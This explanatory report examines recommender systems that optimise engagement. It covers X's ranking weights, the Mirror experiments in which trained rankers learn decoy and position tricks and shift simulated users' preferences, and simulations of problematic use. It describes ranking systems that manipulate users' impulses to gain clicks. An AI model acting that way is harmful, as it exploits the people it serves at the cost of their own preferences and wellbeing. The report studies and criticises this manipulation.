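# Accurate and Exploitative Objectives in Recommender Systems

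## What do recommenders optimise, and what can a rise in engagement mean?

A recommender system is software that picks the few items a particular person will see next from a collection too large to browse. Recommenders fill the feeds of YouTube and TikTok, the product rows on Amazon and the playlists on Spotify. The companies that run them judge them largely by engagement, which is the use that a platform records, such as clicks, watch time, shares and session length. A rise in engagement after a change to the ranking sometimes means that the new version serves people better. It can also mean that people are clicking on more things they would rather have skipped, because the platform logs those clicks in the same way as any others.

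### From a large catalogue to a short list

Large platforms build the list in stages. Brown (2026) describes the usual sequence in *Recommended Selves*, a philosophical study of feeds. Moderation removes items that break the platform's rules. Candidate generation, also called retrieval or recall, cuts a catalogue of perhaps millions of items to about 500 that might interest the user. Ranking then scores each candidate, and re-ranking adjusts the list as a whole, for instance when the highest-scoring posts all come from one creator. The final list shown to the user is called the slate.

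X, formerly Twitter, makes a good concrete case because the company publishes its code. As X (2026) describes the "For You" feed, candidates come from two places: recent posts by accounts the user follows, and posts from everyone else that a similarity search turns up. For the search, one neural network turns the user's history into a string of numbers, another does the same for every post, and the posts that match best go forward. Filters drop duplicates, blocked authors and posts the user has already seen. A transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, then predicts how likely this user is to take each of a range of actions on each remaining post. The actions include liking, replying, reposting, clicking and lingering, and also muting, blocking and reporting. A formula turns the predictions into one number:

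score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

In August 2026 X released the weights its recommender gives to predicted user actions, according to a TechCrunch report that Slashdot quoted. Unwelcome actions have negative weights. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post about the release, gives 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying the link, 0.004 for each expected second of viewing and −234 for a report. If a user has a 10% chance of liking a post, a 1% chance of replying to it and a 0.01% chance of reporting it, and is expected to view it for ten seconds, the post scores 0.05 + 0.05 − 0.0234 + 0.04, or about 0.117. The popular claim that a single report cancels 468 likes is wrong, because the weights multiply predictions about one viewer rather than counts of likes and reports.

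The August code adjusts posts' scores after computing the weighted sum. A second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score and a third keeps 43.75%, posts from accounts the user doesn't follow lose a quarter, and a further step reduces the number of similar posts. The weights also change. Mick reports in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread from early December 2026, that the weight on "not interested" went from −43.2 in August to −55.72.

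X's transformer scores each post without any information about the other candidates. *Understanding or Manipulation* (Zhu, Qin and colleagues, 2022) describes re-ranking models that take the whole candidate list as input. Such a model can learn how the presence of one item changes the odds of a click on its neighbour. This helps it compose a good list, but it can also learn tricks that rely on how users compare items.

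### Why behaviour took over from ratings

A recommender can learn from explicit feedback, such as star ratings, or from implicit feedback, such as purchases, views and clicks. Ratings are scarce and skewed, although they seem more trustworthy. *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2020) cites a survey that collected ratings of randomly chosen items and compared them with the ratings people give unprompted. When people choose what to rate, they mostly rate things they like, and they are more likely to rate things they find very good or very bad.

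Unlike ratings, behavioural data accumulates in every session without anyone having to ask for it. In *Agentic AI*, a comparative history of software that acts for users, Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026) report that engineers also liked it because there was far more of it, they didn't have to work out what three stars meant to a given person, and it recorded what users do rather than what they say. The best-known change in what a platform optimises came around 2011–2012, when YouTube moved from clicks to watch time and session length. One explanation is that YouTube wanted to promote better videos, since click counts rewarded misleading thumbnails and a viewer who stays has presumably found something worth watching. The other is that it wanted more revenue, since longer sessions hold more advertisements. As Gamba and colleagues recognise, both explanations can be true.

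Treating engagement as a sign of what users want relies on revealed preference, the economists' term for the assumption that people's choices show what they want. The assumption is attractive because it takes people's choices seriously and means the platform does not have to decide what is good for them. The economist Amartya Sen criticised it in the 1970s, arguing that observed choices alone cannot show what a person prefers. Brown illustrates Sen's point with a smoker. Someone watching a person light a cigarette cannot tell whether the smoker is enjoying a reward or feeling ashamed of having bought another pack.

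Brown then applies the objection to feeds. Suppose a user skips one video and watches another for twelve seconds. The user may enjoy such videos and want more. Or the clip may have been merely eye-catching, and the user has no preference between the two, would rather have watched the one they skipped, or thinks both are a waste of time. The user may also have been hate-watching, or may have looked up to talk to a spouse. The log shows the same twelve seconds in all six cases. Trattner (2026), in *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?*, describes a user who reads about a serious illness for two weeks while a friend awaits test results for it. The results are reassuring, but the feed keeps showing the user content about the illness.

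Behaviour is still some evidence of what people want. Someone who finishes every episode of a series probably likes it. But the objection undermines the stronger claim that more engagement means more of what people want, which a platform needs if it is to read a rise in engagement as an improvement. Platforms have recently begun to take some explicit requests again. In October 2026 Meta introduced Facebook controls that accept instructions in the user's own words, though, as Trattner notes, it combines them with the existing signals.

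### Two readings of the same rise

Zhu and colleagues write that engagement can rise because a recommender models users' preferences more accurately, or because it better exploits their bounded rationality (the limits of memory, time and attention under which people decide) to draw them into consuming too much.

Suppose a video service learns that a keen baker also enjoys lectures on the chemistry of fermentation. It recommends a few, and the baker watches twenty minutes more each week and is glad to have done so. Now suppose the service learns instead that after eleven at night the baker will sit through almost any clip that cuts off just before the reveal, and it puts those clips at the top. The baker again watches twenty minutes more each week, but wishes the next morning that they had slept instead. The weekly report to management shows the same increase in watch time in both cases.

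A little notation helps to keep the cases apart. For one item and one user, let e be the expected engagement, and split it in two:

e = a + b

Here a is the preference component, which represents what the user wants on reflection or wanted before the system influenced the choice. The bias-driven component, b, comes from impulse, presentation or another cognitive bias. An accurate objective ranks items by a. An ordinary engagement objective ranks them by a + b, which makes it exploitative as this report uses the term, whether or not anyone intended it. Lerman (2026) makes the same point about intent in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, arguing that the systems perform as designed, on signals that diverge from what people value. "Accurate" refers to the objective's target rather than to forecasting skill, so a model could predict every click perfectly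 and still rank by a + b.

The two objectives often rank items the same way. If b were the same for every item, adding it to a would not change the ranking. The rankings differ when one item's advantage in b is larger than another's advantage in a. For example, if a documentary has a = 0.30 and b = 0.02, and a cliffhanger clip has a = 0.12 and b = 0.25, their engagement totals are 0.32 and 0.37. The clip ranks first, although the user wants the documentary much more.

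The additive form is a simplification. Anyone can make the equation true by defining b as e minus a, but the model also assumes that a depends only on the user and the item, and that presentation changes only b. In actual feeds, a much-loved item in fortieth place may get no click because nobody scrolls that far, which would make b negative, and an impulsive click sometimes leads to something the person turns out to love. Real scoring formulas also include more than engagement. The example that Brown reproduces subtracts points for probable clickbait and low-quality news, which is a rough attempt to remove some of b.

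### What feeds the bias-driven component

Position effects are the most familiar reason that engagement with an item can rise without reflecting its merit. People attend to and click on what comes first, even if it isn't better. Lerman describes MusicLab, an experiment that ranked unknown artists' songs by earlier downloads. Songs with an early lead drew further attention, and quality predicted popularity poorly. Some item has to come first on any slate, so a platform can choose which item benefits but cannot remove the effect.

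In the decoy effect, an option looks better beside a similar but worse one. Zhu and colleagues call this comparison bias when it occurs within a slate.

Present bias is the habit of giving too much weight to the next few minutes relative to everything later, which economists sometimes model as a conflict between two selves. Brown cites an experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song that let people set hard-to-override limits on their own phone use. Without being paid to, 78% set binding limits and kept them to the final weeks, and the experiment cut screen time by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. People who were already using their phones only as much as they wanted would have had little reason to set limits.

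Defaults work through inertia, since many people keep whatever setting they find. Gamba and colleagues report a case from automated investment services in which clients who had held only shares stayed at the platform's preset of 50% shares. Autoplay is the comparable default in a video feed, so b depends on the interface as well as the ranking.

### "Exploitation" and "bias" in their other senses

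An exploitative objective exploits the user's weaknesses, but engineers were already using the word "exploitation" in a different, harmless sense. A learning system has to divide its choices between exploring, or trying options it knows little about, and exploiting, or using the options that have done well so far. X's code has an explicit exploration step, which, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, can lift one little-seen post by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers to around the fifteenth or sixteenth place in the feed. A recommender with a perfectly accurate objective would also explore and exploit in this sense.

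"Bias" is more confusing because the same literature uses it in two senses. Chen and colleagues define data bias as a gap between the distribution of the training data and the ideal distribution on which a model should perform well. They sort it into four kinds, which *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) also uses: selection bias (users choose what to rate), exposure bias (users can't click on what they never saw), position bias and conformity bias (people echo public opinion). A cognitive bias is a person's systematic departure from their own considered preferences. Yet *Hybrid Personalization Using Declarative and Procedural Memory Modules of the Cognitive Architecture* (2025) lists position bias and conformity bias among the cognitive biases observed in recommenders. The two senses overlap because a cognitive habit can produce a data bias. For example, people habitually look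 at the top of a list, so the logs contain a surplus of clicks on top items.

Correcting data bias does not separate a from b. The standard check on data bias is to show items at random, so that the recommender's own choices no longer determine what users see. *BPL* (2025), a paper on learning from skewed logs, tests its models on feedback of this kind and refers to recovering users' "true preference". But a lurid thumbnail is still lurid when it is shown at random. If the recorded feedback is a click, a model trained on such data will predict clicks more evenly across the catalogue, with a and b still mixed together. A platform could therefore remove the bias from its logs and use them to build a more effective exploitative recommender.

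### What the user "really" wants

All of this puts a lot of weight on a, and researchers do not agree on what a is.

One candidate standard is what users preferred before the recommender influenced them. Zhu and colleagues apply it with simulated users, who score every item on its own before the recommender shows them anything. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) extend the idea to tastes that change over time. One baseline they propose for safe change is how users would have shifted without the system's interference. They argue that a recommender trained for long-run results has an incentive to shift people's preferences towards ones that are easier to satisfy. The advantage of a standard fixed in advance is that it gives the recommender no credit for doing this.

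People are often glad that their preferences have changed. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) rejects equating manipulation with any significant change in preference. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) argues that only a user's meta-preferences, meaning preferences about which preferences to have, can separate welcome shifts from unwelcome ones. It also objects that Carroll and colleagues implement their baseline as the shift a user would undergo when shown random recommendations, and it does seem odd to call a random feed natural. Brown gives a real example of welcome influence, in which the BBC journalist Ellie House came to realise that she was bisexual after noticing what Netflix and Spotify kept recommending to her.

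A second approach relies on users' own judgement on reflection. Brown builds on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who distinguished first-order desires (wanting to scroll) from second-order desires (wanting, or not wanting, to be moved by that want). A platform can ask users about their second-order desires. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* suggests that Meta could ask people how much time they would want to spend on Facebook next month, and have the recommender take the answer into account. Asking doesn't always measure a preference that already exists, though, because psychologists have found, as Brown acknowledges, that some preferences form only when someone elicits them.

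Later satisfaction is easier to collect, because a platform can ask people afterwards whether their time was well spent. Gamba and colleagues say it is unresolved whether watch time tracks this retrospective value. But a system could still score well by changing people's tastes, since the people it has changed may report being satisfied.

Finally, welfare covers sleep, health and whatever else makes a life go well, including things the user never mentions. Measuring it can reveal harms that every survey of preferences would miss. But it also requires someone other than the user to say what is good for the user, which the use of revealed preference was meant to avoid.

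The choice of standard affects how even ordinary cases are classified. Suppose a feed shows chess clips to someone with no interest in chess. A year later, this person watches for an hour every night, endorses the hobby, remembers the evenings with pleasure and is short of sleep. Under the standard of preferences before influence, most of that hour belongs to b. Under reflection or later satisfaction, it belongs to a, though under a welfare standard the lost sleep might still count against it. Preference before influence is probably the harshest of the four on newly acquired tastes, but it has a practical advantage for experimenters, who can record it before the recommender shows anyone anything.

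## How can bias-driven clicks be measured in a controlled test?

Recording what people preferred before a recommender influenced them is impractical on a live platform, because nobody will judge thousands of items one at a time and a company that shows its customers deliberately bad lists loses revenue. Zhu and colleagues therefore tested simulated users. A simulated user is a function that takes a person's features and a list of items and returns the probability of a click on each item. It can score the same item alone, beside others and after any history, whereas a human participant would remember the earlier rounds.

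They call the framework Mirror. They first released it in October 2022 and published a longer journal version in *ACM Transactions on Information Systems* in 2024.

### Score first, recommend afterwards

Mirror first shows each simulated user every item in a separate one-item list. The probability that the user clicks the item is its initial preference score. Neighbouring items and past interactions with the recommender cannot affect this score because there are none yet. The highest-scoring items are the user's favourites, and the experimenters fix their number in advance.

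A real recommender learns from logs that an earlier recommender generated, so Mirror next generates training logs with two extreme policies. One orders items by their initial scores, and the other chooses items to get clicks, regardless of their scores. The experimenters mix the two sets of logs in different proportions to vary the amount of exploitation in the training data. They then train ordinary recommendation models on the mixed logs, let each model recommend to the same simulated users, and compare the clicks with the initial scores.

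Zhu and colleagues call what they measure "manipulation", and in the journal version they state two assumptions behind the term. The first is that a user's behaviour accurately reflects the user's preferences at that moment. The second, which again does not depend on intent, is that a recommender has manipulated a user if the user's preferences changed during the interaction and the change brought the platform more revenue, such as clicks or purchases.

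### The formulas

Take a list of N items and let pᵢ be the probability that the user clicks on item i. Click-through rate (CTR) is the average of these probabilities:

CTR = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N) / N

Favourite click ratio (FCTR) is the share of expected clicks that go to favourites:

FCTR = (sum of pᵢ over the favourites in the list) / (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N)

If three items have click probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.4 and only the second is a favourite, CTR is 1.8/3 = 0.6 and FCTR is 0.9/1.8 = 0.5.

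A low FCTR alone doesn't show exploitation, since an incompetent recommender would also get few clicks on favourites. Mirror therefore compares each list with an unbiased ranking of the same items. In the experiments this means sorting them by initial score. (The formal definition in the paper compares click probabilities inside the finished list, which is a slightly different thing, because an item's place in the list affects them.) Writing C and F for the CTR and FCTR of the list under test, and C_U and F_U for those of the unbiased ranking, the Manipulation Score is:

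exp( max[(F_U − F)/(F_U + F), 0] + max[(C − C_U)/(C + C_U), 0] )

The score rises as CTR rises and as FCTR falls. A sentence in both versions of the paper reverses these directions, but the formula is clear. The minimum is 1, for a list that gets no more clicks than the unbiased ranking and no smaller a share of them on favourites. The maximum is e², or about 7.4.

Because the formula adds the two terms, a list that attracts more clicks and keeps the favourites' share intact still scores above 1, although it looks like a plain improvement. A poor list, with few clicks and few of them on favourites, also scores above 1. CTR and FCTR side by side are more informative than the single score.

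For recommendations that continue over many rounds, Mirror adds Preference Shift. It has the simulated user score every item alone again in round r, and compares the new ranking of favourites with the original one:

Preference Shift = 1 − (1 − p) × Σ p^(d−1) × (overlap at depth d)

The sum runs over d = 1, 2, 3 and so on. "Overlap at depth d" is the share of the top d items that the two rankings have in common, and p is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the lower places count. The shift ranges from 0 for identical rankings to 1 for rankings with nothing in common. If p is 0.9, swapping the first and second favourites gives a shift of 0.1, and swapping the second and third gives 0.045.

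### A decoy at the top of the list

In the first experiment, a user chooses between ways of travelling, each with a travel time and a price on a common scale. The fast option has time 0.1 and price 0.8. The cheap option has time 0.8 and price 0.2. The decoy resembles the cheap option but is slower and more expensive, with time 1.0 and price 0.4.

When an option appears alone, its click probability depends on the sum of its time and price. The probability is 0.525 for the fast option, 0.500 for the cheap one and 0.401 for the decoy, so the fast option is narrowly the favourite.

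When the user sees several options, a regret model from research on consumer choice takes over. Each option's regret, R, adds up every amount by which some other option beats it on time or price, and the chance of choosing option i is

exp(−Rᵢ) / (exp(−1) + Σ exp(−Rⱼ))

where the exp(−1) term stands for choosing nothing. With only the fast and cheap options in view, the fast one has a regret of 0.6 (it costs that much more) and the cheap one a regret of 0.7 (it takes that much longer), so the fast one does better. Now add the decoy. It is cheaper than the fast option by 0.4, which raises the fast option's regret to 1.0. It beats the cheap option on nothing, so the cheap option's regret stays at 0.7. The cheap option now does better, though neither it nor the fast option has changed.

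Position matters too. The simulated user always looks at the first place, looks at the second with probability 0.8 and at the third with probability 0.6. With the favourite in first place, Zhu and colleagues report click probabilities of 0.38, 0.24 and 0.14 down the list, a CTR of 0.2559 and an FCTR of 0.4992. With the cheap option and its decoy on top and the favourite last, the probabilities become 0.39, 0.21 and 0.19. CTR rises to 0.2642 and FCTR falls to 0.2415. (Recalculating from the printed parameters gives somewhat lower click rates and the same pattern.)

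The paper's second list, which replaces the decoy with a middling option (time 0.45, price 0.5), works as a control. Moving the favourite from first to last place in that list cuts FCTR from 0.4508 to 0.2140 and leaves CTR at 0.2663, so position rather than the decoy accounts for nearly all of the fall in the favourite's share. The decoy increases clicks by about 3%, and that increase would lead a click-trained model to score the rearranged list higher.

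The full experiment uses 100 groups of four such options, with randomised times and prices and a single set of tastes. It compares DeepFM, which scores each item separately, with SetRank, a re-ranking model that takes in the whole list. As the share of decoy-exploiting lists in the training data grew, CTR rose and FCTR fell for both models. DeepFM changed smoothly, while SetRank jumped from one behaviour to the other at a share somewhere between 40% and 80%. When all the training data came from the decoy-exploiting policy, SetRank had the higher CTR and the lower FCTR.

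### Search results

In the second experiment, a neural network trained on real web-search logs replaces the hand-written user model. The network processes a list from top to bottom, so earlier items can change the chance of a click on later ones. Each of 35,000 queries represents a user and has ten candidate documents, and a page shows five of them, drawn at random. The preference-ordered policy sorts the five by initial score. The click-maximising policy tries all 120 orders and picks the one for which the network predicts the most clicks. Zhu and colleagues trained three models on an even mix of the two policies' logs.

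Multiplying CTR by FCTR estimates the clicks on favourites per item shown, and the rest of the CTR is clicks on everything else. The estimate is rough because it multiplies two averages.

| Policy or model | CTR | FCTR | Manipulation Score | Favourite clicks per item | Other clicks per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference-ordered policy | 0.1961 | 0.8383 | 1 | 0.164 | 0.032 |
| DeepFM | 0.2010 | 0.7467 | 1.1217 | 0.150 | 0.051 |
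| LambdaFM | 0.2012 | 0.7188 | 1.1537 | 0.145 | 0.057 |
| SetRank | 0.2031 | 0.7293 | 1.1382 | 0.148 | 0.055 |
| Click-maximising policy | 0.2323 | 0.5500 | 1.3838 | 0.128 | 0.105 |

The two policies showed the same items in different orders. Measured by CTR alone, one was 18% better than the other, but its clicks on favourites were lower, at 0.128 per item shown compared with 0.164. The improvement came from other clicks, which rose from 0.032 to 0.105 per item shown.

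The trained models stayed much closer to the preference-ordered policy. SetRank's CTR was about 1% higher than DeepFM's, with slightly fewer clicks on favourites and more on other items. SetRank also had the best offline scores on the logged data, so the usual checks before deployment would have favoured it too.

LambdaFM doesn't fit the pattern. It scores items separately, as DeepFM does, but trains on pairs of items. It had the highest Manipulation Score of the three models, but SetRank got more clicks. LambdaFM's recommendations drew users away from their favourites for little gain.

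After training only on logs from the click-maximising policy, DeepFM placed the user's favourite item at an average position of 2.56 on the five-item page and the least favourite at 3.47. SetRank had stopped ranking by initial preference and placed both at 3.00, the average that a random order would give.

Zhu and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that real users can be heavily manipulated in this way, because the logs came from real users but the clicks in the experiment were simulated by a network. There is also reason to expect a smaller effect in people. A policy that searches 120 orders for the highest predicted clicks will tend to select orders where the network overestimates them. The experiment uses the same network to simulate the clicks, so these overestimates are counted as real gains.

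### Recommendations over many rounds

The third experiment again uses hand-written users, who see one document at a time for up to 20 rounds. The 100 documents cover ten topics, and each has a hidden quality. Each user has limited time, which higher-quality documents use up more slowly. The preference-ordered policy follows the user's initial interests. The planning policy estimates how many clicks it would collect by staying with a topic for the rest of the session, so it moves users towards topics that keep them in the session longer.

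The planning policy got fewer clicks than the preference-ordered policy for the first nine rounds and more from the tenth. Overall, it had a higher CTR (0.3860 against 0.3633), a lower FCTR (0.2801 against 0.6692) and a larger Preference Shift (0.0203 against 0.0024). Two networks were trained on an even mix of both policies' logs. The network that ignored the user's recent clicks had a CTR of 0.3725 and an FCTR of 0.5283. The network that tracked recent clicks had a CTR of 0.3827, an FCTR of 0.3195 and about twice the Preference Shift of the other network.

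In the fourth experiment the user is again a network, trained this time on logs from games by the Chinese company NetEase. Reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error against a reward, supplies the click-maximising policy. Zhu and colleagues built three types of model in two versions each. The static version works from the user's click history before the test, and the dynamic version adds each new click as it comes. These are the results when all the training data came from the click-maximising policy:

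| Policy or model | CTR | FCTR | Preference Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference-ordered policy | 0.4375 | 0.9998 | 0.6495 |
| GRU, static | 0.4643 | 0.6967 | 0.7575 |
| GRU, dynamic | 0.4855 | 0.6373 | 0.7655 |
| DIN, static | 0.4534 | 0.6917 | 0.7566 |
| DIN, dynamic | 0.4811 | 0.6738 | 0.7640 |
| BERT4Rec, static | 0.4574 | 0.6947 | 0.7558 |
| BERT4Rec, dynamic | 0.4947 | 0.6106 | 0.7687 |
| Click-maximising policy | 0.5515 | 0.5678 | 0.7736 |

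Every dynamic model had a higher CTR, a lower FCTR and a larger Preference Shift than its static counterpart, but the differences in Preference Shift were tiny. The absolute level of Preference Shift also means little, because most of the shift in this experiment would happen to these simulated users under any recommendations. Under the preference-ordered policy, shown in the first row of the table, practically every click went to an initial favourite, and the users' rankings still moved by 0.65.

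### Why some models learn more of it

DeepFM gives an item the same score for a given user regardless of the items around it, so it cannot represent that the cheap option gets more clicks when the decoy is beside it. Exploitative logs can still distort its scores, because they contain many clicks on middling items that the earlier policy had placed well, and DeepFM attributes those clicks to the items themselves. SetRank can represent the decoy effect and arrange the list to produce it. Similarly, a model that tracks recent clicks can learn that one click makes another more likely, and can recommend the first item to increase the chance of a click on the second.

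In the search experiment, the extra capacity did no harm when the logs were nearly clean, and SetRank had the highest FCTR of the three models. (The paper reverses its labels for the mixes in this passage, but its explanation makes the meaning clear.) The usual order was reversed in the games experiment, where the static models had the higher CTR, the lower FCTR and the larger Preference Shift on mostly clean data. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the dynamic models had fitted to recent clicks that had no bearing on what the preference-ordered policy showed.

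The training data seem to matter at least as much as the type of model. In the search experiment, DeepFM trained on a slightly more exploitative mix scored as more manipulative than SetRank trained on a slightly cleaner one. On a real platform, the training data come largely from the previous recommender, so a company that went back to a simpler model would still be training it on the more complex model's successes. Zhu and colleagues favour treating recommendation as an optimisation problem with a limit on manipulation.

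### What a first score leaves out

The initial preference score is a click probability, so it measures a + b for an item shown alone. The cliffhanger clip from the earlier example would therefore still outscore the documentary. Mirror would then list the clip among the user's favourites, and a feed made up of such clips would have a perfect FCTR. The method detects only the part of b that comes from the order of items, within a list or over a session, and not the part that comes from the item itself. Zhu and colleagues say that they study only these two sources of manipulation, but their assumption that behaviour reflects the preferences of the moment is still revealed preference, and Sen's objection applies to it.

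FCTR also counts a click on any option other than the user's favourite fully against the list, even when the two options score almost the same. In the travel example, the favourite has an initial score of 0.525 and the cheap runner-up has 0.500, so a user who chooses the runner-up loses very little by those scores, but the list still gets the full penalty.

Some of the influence that items have on each other is legitimate. A tent is worth more to someone who has just found a sleeping bag, and the second episode of a series is worth little before the first. Scores for single items miss this, so a recommender that showed such items together would gain clicks and appear to be exploiting users. *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (2020) lists several biases that arise when people see items together, including distinction bias, the tendency for two items to look more different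 side by side than they do apart. But comparison can also inform people, and which view is distorted seems to depend on the choice. Judging a film alone seems fairer because people watch it by itself, whereas most people choosing between two train tickets would want to see both.

There is some evidence that decoys in lists influence people. In a pilot study, *Decoy Effect in Search Interaction*, Chen and Sakai (2023) examined two public datasets of human search behaviour and found that a document with an inferior companion on the page could be more likely to attract a click, and could also get a higher usefulness score. This supports Mirror's premise but complicates the interpretation. If the decoy makes people rate the document as more useful, either it has distorted their judgement as well as their clicks, or it has helped them see what was good about the document. Asking people whether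 the document was useful can't distinguish between these explanations.

A changed preference may also result from learning, as with the chess viewer. In the third experiment, for example, the planning policy gets its extra clicks by moving users towards higher-quality documents. Mirror records a large loss of favourite clicks there, but a user who had discovered a better topic might well consider the recommendations good advice.

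The simulation by Carroll and colleagues shows more clearly how much the choice of baseline matters. One recommender's engagement score was 7.49 when judged by the preferences users held at the time, but −0.08 when judged by the preferences the same users had started with. Training with a penalty for shifting preferences lowered the first score to 5.28 but raised the second to 6.21.

### Newer simulations, and whether to believe them

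No independent replication of Mirror's four experiments seems to have appeared. Later work has mostly changed the simulated user or the question.

Mirror's users have no sleep to lose and no regrets the next morning. Livella, Bolis and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives*, built users who can be worse off. Each user can pursue a goal, wait, or go on social media, where brief use may slide into prolonged use with unpleasant aftereffects. The user values each action by a mixture of planning, which looks ahead, and habit, which repeats whatever has paid off:

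value = β × planned value + (1 − β) × habitual value

Since the researchers wrote the rewards themselves, they know which behaviour is best for the user in the long run. They class a user as addicted when the user chooses short-term rewards too often compared with that behaviour. Unlike Mirror, this method does not rely on a first click, but it does depend on the researchers' own definition of welfare.

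The researchers ran 200 simulations of 100,000 steps for each type of user. With a recommender optimized only for engagement, users for whom most content was addictive usually became addicted. Users for whom most content was not addictive gradually left the platform, and balanced use was rare. Adding a second module, rewarded when users declined content, reduced addiction but led many users to leave. Letting both modules learn from every interaction produced more balanced use, and this held when the researchers raised the number of content types from four to 16. According to the abstract, engagement did not suffer, but the paper gives no engagement figures. The researchers acknowledge that the data are synthetic and the users simplified.

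In *Balancing Benefits and Risks*, Bolis, Livella and colleagues (2025) ran 900 simulations per setting on an earlier version of the model and found that more planning led to less addiction. When they hid the healthy state from the simulated users, many more became addicted, even with planning and habit weighted equally. Planning had protected users because they knew their alternatives accurately, which real people may not. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) notes more generally that such modelling choices, including bounded rationality, strongly affect what simulations predict.

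Other researchers use large language models as simulated users. Xu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling and Simulating Short-Video Addiction Behaviors via Economic Addiction Theory*, fitted an economic model of habit to viewing logs. In this model, time spent watching first makes the next video more appealing and later causes fatigue. They trained a language model to reproduce this pattern, then had it "watch" sessions reordered to give less popular categories more prominence. Fatigue set in after about 2.3 minutes, down from 6.7.

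This is weaker evidence than it looks. The model measures appeal as a predicted click rate plus the fraction of each video watched, so an absorbing documentary series and a compulsive binge could produce the same curve. The fitted habit model also supplied both the training reward for the simulated users and the measure used to evaluate the result. Xu and colleagues suggest that platforms could also use such a simulator to retain adult users for longer by scheduling content to keep them from burning out.

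In *A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) took two existing user simulators based on language models and changed only the instruction about how active the user was. In one of them, Agent4Rec, average satisfaction with film recommendations rose from 3.18 for less active users to 7.44 for highly active ones. They then made the recommendations much worse, with nine poor items for every good one, and the highly active users still reported 6.51, more than the less active users had reported for good recommendations. Among real users of the same film site, more active people gave lower ratings on average. A researcher who used such a simulator to test whether heavy use is satisfying would therefore be measuring the effect of the prompt.

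The other simulator they tested had passed an earlier check. *SimUSER* (2025) reports that its simulated users ranked three recommenders in the same order as standard accuracy measures did. This is some evidence that the simulated users have realistic tastes, but it doesn't show that they are impulsive or suggestible in the ways people are, which measuring b requires.

A controlled test can partly measure bias-driven clicks by deliberately varying how users choose. *Quantifying the Potential to Escape Filter Bubbles* (2025) instructs some simulated users to try things outside their tastes and others to trust whatever ranks highest, and retrains the recommender on their choices after every round. Comparing the groups helps to separate the recommender's effects from those of the users' own tendencies. *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?*, another recent benchmark, instead tests whether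 language models that choose products, papers or job candidates are themselves susceptible to bias.

Outsiders cannot apply Mirror to a commercial platform, because it needs the ranking model's raw output and the complete set of items. *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?* (2023) tried to work around this for Amazon's book recommendations. It used a measure called Barrier-to-Exit, which estimates how hard a recommender makes it for users to change their preferences, and tested whether changing them had become harder over time. Its data came from a real shop but were only a biased fraction of the data Amazon's recommender uses.

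## Can a platform separate preference from impulse in its own data?

A platform must estimate the preference component before it can rank by it. Zhu and colleagues worked with simulated users, who could score every item in advance, but a real platform mostly has logs. At best, it can use them to find the expected engagement e for a given user and item, and many different values of a and b add up to the same e.

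Here are two ways of splitting the engagement totals of the documentary and the cliffhanger clip from the earlier example:

| Item | Total (e) | First split (a + b) | Second split (a + b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 0.32 | 0.30 + 0.02 | 0.10 + 0.22 |
| Cliffhanger clip | 0.37 | 0.12 + 0.25 | 0.35 + 0.02 |

Under the first split, the user wants the documentary more, while under the second, the user wants the clip more and clicks on the documentary mainly because of its attractive cover. Both splits produce the same click rates, 0.32 and 0.37. Statisticians call this an identification problem because even unlimited data of the same kind would only measure those rates more precisely and wouldn't show which split is correct.

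Time spent has the same problem. *System-2 Recommenders* (Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues, 2024) discusses a model by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan in which people keep scrolling past the point where they would like to stop, and the platform sees only how long the session lasts. In that model, users keep visiting as long as the visits are worthwhile on balance, and quit altogether when the visits no longer are. The platform may therefore discover the overuse only after the user has left.

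To get any further, a platform has to add a second signal, an assumption about how people behave, or (in practice) both.

### Ratings as a second equation

Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, add ratings. In their model every item has some enrichment u for a given user, which is the value the user gets from it, and some temptation v, which is its immediate pull regardless of that value. The user picks the option with the highest choice score:

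choice score = λ_C × u + (1 − λ_C) × v

The user then rates the item according to a feedback score, which mixes the same two quantities in different proportions:

feedback score = λ_F × u + (1 − λ_F) × v

The weights λ_C and λ_F lie between 0 and 1 and differ from person to person. Anwar and colleagues assume that λ_F is larger than λ_C, so enrichment counts for more when people rate something than when they choose it. They justify this by saying that rating usually involves more deliberate thought. They also cite a study of the DVD rental service Quickflix, where the films people put in their queues differed from the ones they watched first. This is good evidence that choices depend on when people make them, though it concerns queues rather than ratings.

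If the weights are known, the choice and feedback scores give two equations in two unknowns, enrichment and temptation. Suppose a thriller has a choice score of 5 and a feedback score of 5, and a documentary has 2 and 4.5. If the user gives enrichment a weight of 0.25 when choosing and 0.75 when rating, with the remaining weight on temptation, the thriller's enrichment is 5 and the documentary's is 5.75. The documentary is worth more to the user, but its low temptation (0.75) lowers both of its scores below the thriller's.

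But suppose the user's ratings reflect enrichment alone, so that λ_F is 1. The documentary's enrichment is then just its rating, 4.5, and the thriller is better. Both sets of weights satisfy the assumption and reproduce all four scores exactly. A little algebra shows what is going on:

u = feedback score + k × (feedback score − choice score), where k = (1 − λ_F) / (λ_F − λ_C)

The estimate is the rating plus a bonus for items that people rate higher than they choose, and the size of the bonus depends on the weights. So for a single user, knowing only that λ_F is larger than λ_C isn't enough to tell which item is more enriching.

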